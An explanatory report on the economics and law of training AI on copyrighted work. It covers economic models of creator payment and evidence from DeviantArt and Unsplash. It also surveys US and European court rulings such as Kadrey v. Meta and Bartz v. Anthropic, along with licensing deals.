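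The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine opposed copyright and patents long before generative AI. In WashU's *Economists say copyright and patent laws are killing innovation; hurting economy*, they argue that creators have many other ways to make money, and that licence fees make new work more expensive to create. In *Boldrin and Levine, "The case against intellectual property"*, Stallman highlights their explanation of why people would pay a high price for the first copy of a work that anyone may copy.

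The first copy is valuable because its owner can sell further copies while they are still scarce. If a bookseller expects to earn $2,000 before rivals catch up, the author can charge up to $2,000 for the manuscript. That is too little for a book that cost $6,000 to write, but more than three times the cost of one that took $600. Cheap creation therefore makes Boldrin and Levine's argument stronger than when they made it.

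Boldrin and Levine's mechanism is weakest for digital files, which rivals can copy within minutes. Landes and Posner object that once every copy can produce more copies, hardly anyone except the first copier and the most impatient readers will buy from the author. Econlib (2003), an economics website, notes that fashion houses innovate constantly with little legal protection, but also that the people who pay high prices for Gucci products are not the ones who copy them. Fashion therefore shows that some industries can do without protection, but not that this mechanism is the reason.

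The case for doing without copyright is stronger for commissioned work. A shop that orders a product description pays before the text exists, so the copywriter doesn't need copyright to get paid.

Historical evidence suggests that some copyright protection encourages creative work but that extending it adds little. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a review for the European Parliament, cites research finding that composers wrote more and better operas in the parts of Italy where Napoleon's conquest introduced copyright. Later extensions of copyright in Britain and the United States raised book prices but had little or no effect on new writing.

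Cheap creation also gives people a new way to abuse copyright. Landes and Posner warned that if the law protected ideas, people would rush to claim them and wait for later authors to pay, because ideas cost so little to produce. If AI makes melodies just as cheap, someone could generate millions and demand payment from any songwriter who later used one. Copyright forbids only copying, so a songwriter who had never heard the melody would not infringe, but might have to prove they had never heard it.

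The case for weaker protection is much less convincing for work that AI does not make cheap. A biographer who spends three years in archives still has a large first-copy cost to recover. Copyright may not be enough to let the biographer recover it, because it does not stop competition from books that copy nothing from the biography.

### Why AI might still need paid creators

The main reply to the case for free use is that AI companies need new human work to train on, and free use may reduce its supply. Peukert distinguishes the stock of existing works from the flow of new ones. Paying for a novel published in 1995 cannot add to the novels written that year, but the prospect of payment may affect whether someone writes one next year.

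An AI company that trains on 100 million works, a tenth of which go out of date each year, needs ten million new works a year to keep up. In Peukert's model, if creators cut their output by a fifth, the AI's value to its users falls to 0.8^m of its original level, where m measures how much fresh work matters. That is a loss of 20% if m is 1 and about 2% if m is 0.1.

Peukert lists the importance of new work among the gaps in the evidence, and it probably varies a lot. In one experiment with personalised news recommendations, the benefit disappeared after a day and a half without new data. But a model that has learned to write clear English from old books is unlikely to lose that ability. Companies can also pay experts to write training material, which requires no change in copyright.

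*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a model by Yang and Zhang in which generous fair use raises welfare when training data are abundant but lowers it when new human work is scarce. A fair use rule that suited the first generation of AI models could therefore be wrong for later ones.

### One buyer and many creators

In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue that both free use and strict property rights fail. In their model, one AI company buys work from many creators. It offers each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creators then decide how hard to work. The company trains on the results and earns more when its answers are more accurate.

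With free use, the price is zero and creators do no work. This extreme result follows from the assumption that they have no other income. Real writers can also earn money from readers and employers, and many enjoy writing, so free use would more plausibly reduce their work than end it.

Under strict property rights the company has to pay, but it pays too little. Suppose each hour of an original illustrator's work is worth $100 to the company. The first hour costs the illustrator $1 in effort and lost time, the second $2, and so on, so the illustrator works 50 hours at $50 an hour and 60 hours at $60. The best outcome for society is 100 hours, but the company would have to pay $100 an hour and would make no profit. It makes $2,400 at $60 an hour and $2,500, the most it can, at $50. To get a 51st hour, it would have to raise the rate for the first 50 too.

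Hours worked fall less far below the best level for society when creators make similar work. At the best level, the value of one more hour equals its cost, ch, where h is hours worked and c is a constant. The company stops where that value equals 2ch. If the value of an extra hour is constant, as for the original illustrator, h is half the best level. If thousands of creators make similar pictures, the value of an extra hour is roughly proportional to 1/h². Then h³ falls by half, so h is about 79% of the best level.

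Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The penalty is that original creators' work falls further short of what would be best for society, even if the company pays them more per hour than other creators.

The result depends on the company's power to set prices. Several AI companies now compete, and a creator can license the same picture to more than one of them, so the actual shortfall may be smaller.

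Dai and colleagues also study what happens over time if the company must pay every creator the same price. As AI gets better, conventional creators rely on it more, so their works become more alike and less useful for training. The company then offers a lower price, and original creators may leave. Without them, the model's accuracy K can never exceed the level at which K(σ² + λK)β² = 1, however much conventional work the company buys. Here σ² is the size of the errors that conventional creators share, β is how strongly those errors affect their work, and λ is how much those errors grow as AI improves. If σ² and β are both 1, the limit on K is 1 when λ is 0 and 0.5 when λ is 2.

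This is a possible long-run limit. AI models have kept improving quickly even as AI text has spread across the web. Dai and colleagues also concede that original creators would stay if the company could recognise their work and pay more for it.

Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains for all creators, as music collecting societies do. It sets an hourly rate that leads to the best amount of work, then uses a fixed payment to divide the gains. In the example, the illustrator would earn $100 an hour for 100 hours and give back a fixed $2,500, so the company would pay a net $7,500 for work worth $10,000.

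| | Company sets the price | Intermediary, gains split equally |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 50 | 100 |
| Company's profit | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Illustrator's gain after costs | $1,250 | $2,500 |
| Total gain | $3,750 | $5,000 |

The intermediary in the model knows how original each creator is and how hard each one works. A real intermediary would have to find this out, and every creator would have a reason to exaggerate both.

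### When payment costs creators their customers

Paying creators for training data can also reduce sales of their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version of the model that Chaimanowong cites. The model has one platform, two creators of different quality, and customers with different tastes. Customers can buy a creator's work or use the platform's AI, which trains on both creators' work and can match any taste.

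The platform first decides whether to offer AI and whether to pay creators for training. It then sets one price for both creators' work and another for AI work. Next, the creators decide whether to stay and, if the platform pays for training, whether to allow it. Finally, the customers choose.

Without payment for training, the weaker creator stays on the platform only if sales cover the cost of being there. If that creator leaves, the platform loses the training material and its AI gets worse, so the platform keeps the price of human work low enough for the weaker creator to make some sales. With payment, the weaker creator stays for the share of AI revenue, so the platform can raise the price of human work and push customers towards AI.

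The table applies the formulas to a platform with 1,000 customers, using the quality values and revenue share from Luo and colleagues' illustration. A picture that suits a customer's taste exactly is worth $70 if the better creator made it, $40 if the weaker one did and $55 if AI did. Creators get 30% of the revenue from their own sales. If the platform pays for training, they also split 30% of AI revenue equally.

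| | No payment for training | Payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human-made picture | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | $55 | $55 |
| Better creator's sales | 349 | 75 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 49 | 0 |
| AI sales | 602 | 925 |
| Better creator's income | $3,675 | $9,037 |
| Weaker creator's income | $516 | $7,631 |
| Platform's income | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Consumer surplus | $6,209 | $281 |

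In this example, both creators earn much more when the platform pays them, and the total gain rises by about $2,600. Payment is counterproductive only if the aim is to keep people buying human work or to protect customers, who lose almost all their surplus. The platform would pay here only if the law required it, but it would choose to pay if the creators' costs were high enough.

The result holds only if creators who leave can take their work out of the AI's training material. If the platform has permanent rights to the work, it has less reason to protect the creators' sales. Customers must also find it easy to get what they want from the AI, since the weaker creator can regain sales if prompting takes enough effort.

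At the prices in the table, a payment of only about 2% of AI revenue would cover the weaker creator's costs of $516. The model does not include whether creators who no longer have customers would keep making new work, which matters most for the supply of training material.

### What artists did on DeviantArt

DeviantArt, one of the largest websites where artists show their pictures, provides evidence on whether creators withdraw their work. On 11 November 2022 it launched an AI image generator, DreamUp, and by default included all artworks on the site in its training data. After protests, it changed the default two days later.

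From 2021 to 2023, *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 4,947 artists who did not use AI. It used difference-in-differences to compare digital artists, whose pictures AI can easily imitate, with makers of jewellery, dolls and other crafts. After the AI launch, the number of works digital artists published each month fell 21% relative to the craft artists, with a rough uncertainty range of 6% to 34%. A simpler method gives a 12% fall, which could be due to chance.

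The artists seem to have withheld work from DeviantArt without making less. Among 1,467 artists who also had professional or business accounts on Instagram, digital artists published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but about the same number on Instagram (an estimated fall of 6%, with a range from a fall of 18% to a rise of 8%). The popularity of the works that artists still posted on DeviantArt, relative to those they posted only on Instagram, was about the same as before.

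Peukert describes Lin's result as a 21% fall in production, which is misleading because Lin concludes that production did not change. An AI company that trains only on DeviantArt loses as much when an artist hides a picture as when the artist never draws it. Audiences and other artists lose less if the picture is on Instagram.

The fall is also hard to attribute to training alone because several other image generators had opened to the public in the preceding months. On DeviantArt, established artists who adopted AI published 55% to 60% more works, so those who didn't may have posted less because of more competition for attention. Lin, however, found no evidence that AI pictures drew attention away from other artists, and reports that most artists on the site began to complain only when they learned about the training default.

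A study of the photography site Unsplash better separates the effects of AI training from those of competition, because it examines what happened when the site released photographs for training. Peukert, a co-author, reports that uploads fell by roughly 20%. An earlier version, which Lin cites, found a 40% fall among people whose photographs were in the released collection.

Neither study tested whether payment would bring the work back. Some DeviantArt protesters described the training as theft, and a small royalty might not satisfy someone who objects to any use of their work for training. Peukert cites evidence that artists spend more time on their art when they expect to earn more from it, but that evidence concerns ordinary income, not payments for training.

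### Comparing the remedies

Courts have so far disagreed about when AI companies may train on copyrighted work without permission, so legislators may have to choose a rule. Peukert compares four options, and Dai and colleagues' intermediary is a fifth. A compulsory licence, which Peukert calls a statutory licence, lets any company train on any work if it pays a fee set by a public authority. If the fee is a percentage of AI revenue, it works like a levy, a charge paid into a fund for creators.

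| Remedy | Access to existing work | Money for new work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Full | None | Creators may withhold work or make less |
| Free use unless the creator objects | Shrinks as creators opt out | None | Least access for companies that creators distrust |
| Individual licences | Only work whose owners the company can find and pay | Yes, mostly for large rights holders | Cost of finding and bargaining with owners |
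| Intermediary that bargains for creators | Members' work | Yes | Measuring each creator's contribution |
| Compulsory licence with a levy | Full | Yes | Setting the rate and dividing the fund |

Peukert ranks compulsory licences highest under most assumptions and free use with an opt-out lowest, because opt-outs reduce access and nobody is paid. The ranking leaves out the value artists place on being able to refuse. It also assumes that payment will lead to enough new work, which the DeviantArt study cannot confirm.

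Individual licences are expensive because ownership is often unclear. Nobody can identify or find the owners of about 13% of copyrighted books in the EU, and clearing the rights to old works can cost 20 to 50 times as much as digitising them. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that such costs make negotiation impossible and finds that a rule applied after the fact, like fair use, can work better than either full copyright or no copyright. Under such a rule, as *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* describes it, companies could train freely, and rights holders who were harmed could then claim compensation.

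The right rate for a levy is the lowest one that brings in enough new work. In Peukert's model, a higher rate only raises prices and administrative costs. Peukert cites an estimate that Americans get $97 billion a year in consumer surplus from AI, compared with $7 billion in industry revenue. A 1% levy on that revenue would raise $70 million, or $70 each for a million creators before administrative costs, which is unlikely to encourage anyone to produce more work.

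Peukert argues that customers would pay most of any royalty, but in Peukert's formulas their share depends on competition. A 10% royalty on an AI company that charges the monopoly price costs the company twice as much as it costs its customers. If competition has pushed the price down to a tenth of the most any customer would pay, customers lose 4.5 times as much as the company. Both calculations leave out any benefit from fresher training material.

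Dividing the fund may be harder than raising it. If every work earned an equal share, someone could generate 10,000 pictures and claim 10,000 shares, much as fraudsters collect from music services' shared royalty pools. Paying according to originality would remove that incentive, but someone would have to judge the originality of millions of works.

Setting the rate for a compulsory licence may get harder. Dai and colleagues point out that an authority can now use the prices people pay for books and pictures in ordinary markets as a guide. Those prices will no longer be available if creators come to sell mainly to AI companies. American law already has compulsory licences for some uses of music and television broadcasts. Letting creators bargain collectively would probably require an exemption from competition law.

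None of these remedies limits how much AI work reaches the market, so readers and reviewers would have just as much to sort through.

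## Court rulings, settlements and licences

In the United States, judges decide case by case whether an AI company must pay for the works it trains on, and their decisions affect the cost of building a model. A separate rule on whether anyone can own a model's output affects what sellers can charge for it.

Copying a whole book without permission normally infringes copyright. AI companies defend it as fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors listed in the Copyright Act: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for that work. The market effect usually matters most, because authors have less reason to write if copying takes their customers.

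Copying is also more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose. In June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California agreed that training a language model is highly transformative, but they disagreed about the market effect.

### Dilution in Kadrey v. Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria considered three ways training could harm the market for a book.

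One way a model could hurt a book's sales is by letting people read the book without paying. Llama did not make this possible. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, neither side's expert reported getting more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

The authors relied mainly on the licence fees that Meta had not paid them as evidence of harm. Chhabria refused to count these fees because the argument is circular. For example, a novelist might have charged a reviewer $50 to quote a paragraph. If the lost $50 counted as harm, every unpaid use would be harmful and none could be fair use.

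The third kind of harm is dilution, and Chhabria thought it would often win such cases for authors. A model can help people produce millions of works that don't copy any particular book but compete with the books it was trained on. Meta and a group of law professors argued that only outputs that infringe copyright should count. Chhabria answered that an AI romance still substitutes for a human one when a reader buys it instead. Earlier courts could ignore such indirect competition because they usually compared one new work with one old one.

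Chhabria expected the damage to be uneven. Images, news, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels seemed vulnerable. Readers would still buy Agatha Christie, but an unknown crime writer might never sell enough to keep writing.

The authors lost anyway, because they had barely raised dilution. Their complaint did not mention it, and their evidence was an expert's brief discussion of reports that AI books were flooding Amazon. Meta had the burden of proving fair use, and its expert had found no effect on the authors' sales shortly after the release of Llama 3. Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama in particular could write such books, whether they competed with these authors' books, and how many sales they took from them.

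He also asked how much of the harm came from the copying. Suppose a novelist would earn $6,000 from a book without AI competition, $5,000 if AI companies trained only on out-of-copyright books, and $4,400 if they also trained on copyrighted ones. AI then costs the novelist $1,600, but only $600 of that comes from the copying.

The ruling binds only the thirteen authors, and Chhabria wrote that it did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

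### Bartz v. Anthropic and its settlement

Two days earlier, in a similar case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep permanently was not (Publishers Weekly, *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*).

Alsup dismissed the fear of competing works by comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many books. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, calls the analogy absurd because of AI's speed and scale. Chhabria made much the same objection.

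Competition alone can't be infringement, as the school analogy suggests. Novelists learn from other people's novels, then take some of their readers, and owe those authors nothing. But a school class might produce one novelist in twenty years, while one person with a model can publish a hundred books in a single year. The dilution theory is difficult to apply because copyright law has no established point at which lawful competition becomes too much, so judges would have to choose one.

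Alsup was much harder on the piracy. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*, he found that each pirated copy displaced a sale, and that buying a print copy later did not excuse the download. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, so Anthropic could have owed between $362 million and $72 billion for 482,000 books.

Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 a book, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees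 too high.

Many authors will receive less than $3,000, because lawyers' fees come out of the fund and authors often share the payment with a publisher. If fees took a fifth and the publisher took half of the rest, the author would get $1,200. Authors who had not registered their copyright in time get nothing, which probably excludes many self-published authors.

The $3,000 per book is compensation for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy one copy of each book and train on it. At $20 a copy, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million, under 1% of the settlement.

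### The Copyright Office and the first appeal

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, concluded in a May 2025 report that some AI training may be fair use and some may not (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026). The Office endorsed the dilution theory and, unlike Chhabria, was willing to count lost licence fees where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. Courts may consider its views but don't have to follow them.

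Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for training a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. In February 2025, a Delaware trial court counted lost licence fees as market harm. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the court held that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, even if Thomson Reuters had never used its own data to train AI.

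| Does this harm count against the AI company? | Copies or direct replacements | Lost fees for training | A flood of competing works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadrey v. Meta | Yes, but not shown | No | Yes, but not shown |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Yes, for pirated copies | No | No |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (trial court) | Yes, and shown | Yes | Not considered |
| Copyright Office report | Yes | Yes, if a market exists or is likely | Yes |

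Ross lost its appeal on 29 September 2026, in the first federal appeals ruling on fair use and AI training. According to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 practice memos for Ross, each with a legal question and passages from court opinions that answered it well or badly. The contractor's staff used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. Ross advertised its tool as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched.

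The harm was therefore easy to see, and the appeals court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Ross's tool only found existing passages and wrote nothing new. Jahner (2026) adds in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and that Ross competed more directly with the owner of the copied material than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. The appeals court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. As of 5 November, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

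### Europe and Britain

European Union law has no general fair use rule, but a 2019 directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has reserved that right. This resembles free use with an opt-out, the option Peukert ranks lowest.

Two rulings in November 2025 disagreed on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from. The High Court in London found that Stability AI's image generator does not store Getty Images' photographs and so contains no copies of them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. A week later, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, after OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that this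 was copying not covered by the exception for text and data mining. Both were lower-court rulings, and the losing side could seek an appeal.

The British case also shows that a company can avoid a strict national rule by training its models abroad. A levy on sales of AI services would be harder to avoid, because it would depend on where the customers are.

### Who owns what a model makes

In the United States, a work made by a machine alone cannot be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. The Copyright Office said in January 2025 that writing prompts does not by itself make someone the author of the result. People can hold copyright in the parts they write or alter themselves, and in their selection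 and arrangement of AI material. In 2023, for example, the Office protected the text and layout of a comic book but not its AI-generated pictures.

If the rule worked perfectly, it would push prices down. Rivals could copy an AI-made book and sell it for a few cents, so its author could not keep charging the $6 from the earlier example.

Someone copying a book rarely knows whether it is protected. None of the novels Chakrabarty and colleagues studied had a statement on whether it contained AI text. Someone who copies an apparently AI-written novel may find that a person wrote half the chapters. The rule matters more if the author sues, because American authors must first register the work with the Copyright Office, which requires them to disclose substantial AI content.

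Ownership hardly matters for a product description, since a rival shop can generate its own for a few cents, but it does matter for work that earns money over many years. Suppose a toy company expects a cartoon character to bring in $100,000 if nobody else can use it and $20,000 if anyone can. The company would pay up to $80,000 more for an illustrator's character, which it can own, than for a generated one. That premium is smaller if trademark law would protect the character anyway, or if the illustrator only has to rework a generated drawing. Software companies can also protect their code by keeping it secret.

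The law also gives human artists little protection against imitation. Copyright does not cover style, so a novel can imitate a living writer without infringing, as long as it does not copy their text or characters.

### Who gets paid for licences

Some AI companies pay for licences although they may not need them. A licence can include a supply of new articles or access to archives that are not public, and it removes the risk of a lawsuit. If a company sees a 40% chance of losing a case that would cost it $3,000 a book, it should pay up to $1,200 a book to avoid the case. The price of a licence therefore depends partly on the company's chance of losing in court, and would fall if appeals courts adopted Alsup's view and rise if they adopted Chhabria's.

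Most contracts are private, so the sums below come mainly from press reports.

| Buyer | Seller | Reported payment | What reaches creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | News Corp | More than $250 million over five years, partly as credits for OpenAI's products | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | The New York Times | $20–25 million a year | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | HarperCollins | $5,000 a book for three years | Half, if the author agrees |
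| Several AI companies | Shutterstock | $104 million in 2023 | A share, through a fund for contributors |
| Udio, a music generator | Universal Music | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The book deal is the clearest example of what a licence pays an individual creator. An author receives $2,500 for three years, or about $830 a year, which is useful extra income but far less than the cost of writing a book. At $5,000 each, three-year licences for the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost $2.4 billion.

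News publishers usually own what their staff write, so employees have no automatic right to a share of the licence money. Whether freelancers get a share depends on their contracts. Image libraries must divide their fees among huge numbers of pictures. Their income can also be unstable, as Shutterstock's steep fall in revenue from data and other services suggests.

These deals favour sellers with large catalogues. In the Kadrey case, Meta was willing to pay for books but found licensing too hard to organise, partly because publishers often lacked the right to license their authors' books for training. Judge Chhabria expected publishers to obtain those rights and sell licences in bulk if courts required AI companies to pay. A self-published novelist would need a collecting society or similar body to take part.

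### Do the 2026 market studies supply the missing evidence?

Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study of Amazon novels as an answer to the questions in the Kadrey ruling. Their study and Goldberg and Lam's study of stock images together answer some of those questions.

| Chhabria's question | Evidence from the market studies |
|---|---|
| Can the defendant's model produce competing works? | AI works are common, but detectors don't show which company's model made them |
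| Do they compete with the plaintiff's works? | Yes for self-published genre fiction and stock images, but there is little evidence on memoirs or literary fiction |
| How many sales do they take? | Sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and human-written novels earned less at launch in seven of eight genres |
| Would a model trained without copyrighted works do less harm? | Neither study tests this |

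This is much more evidence than the plaintiffs in Kadrey had. Because Meta had moved for judgment without a trial, they needed only enough evidence for a jury to find in their favour. Evidence like this would probably get a photographer's claim past that stage, since the image study compares markets that AI could enter with markets it could not.

The evidence on books is weaker. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that their study documents AI's "depressive effect" on sales of human-written books, but they describe their comparisons as associational, which means the comparisons do not prove cause. A defendant's expert would argue that something else caused the fall in revenue.

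A defendant could also use the market studies, because courts weigh the public benefits of the copying, especially its contribution to new creative work, along with the harm. In its summary of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the U.S. Copyright Office notes that this consideration favoured Meta. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that readers gained modestly from AI books would help an AI company argue this.

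The most serious objection is that competition from works that copy nothing is not infringement. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept this and argue that any legal wrong lies in the earlier copying of books to train the model. They acknowledge that copyright law offers no remedy to authors whose books the AI company did not copy, however many sales they lose.

That concession creates a problem for their own data. Every novel in the sample came out in 2023 or later, so many appeared after the competing models had finished training. A novelist whose 2025 book sells badly may have lost income to AI, but the company did not copy that book to build the model. The novelist would have to show harm to older books that the company did copy, and the sample contains none.

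Even for those older books, the novelist would need to separate the $600 from the $1,600. The closest evidence is the blind test of short passages, in which general readers preferred the AI text more often after researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works. This suggests that copying an author's books makes a model a stronger competitor to that author. But the models had probably learned from many copyrighted books before the fine-tuning, so the test does not show how well a model would write that had never trained on any copyrighted books.
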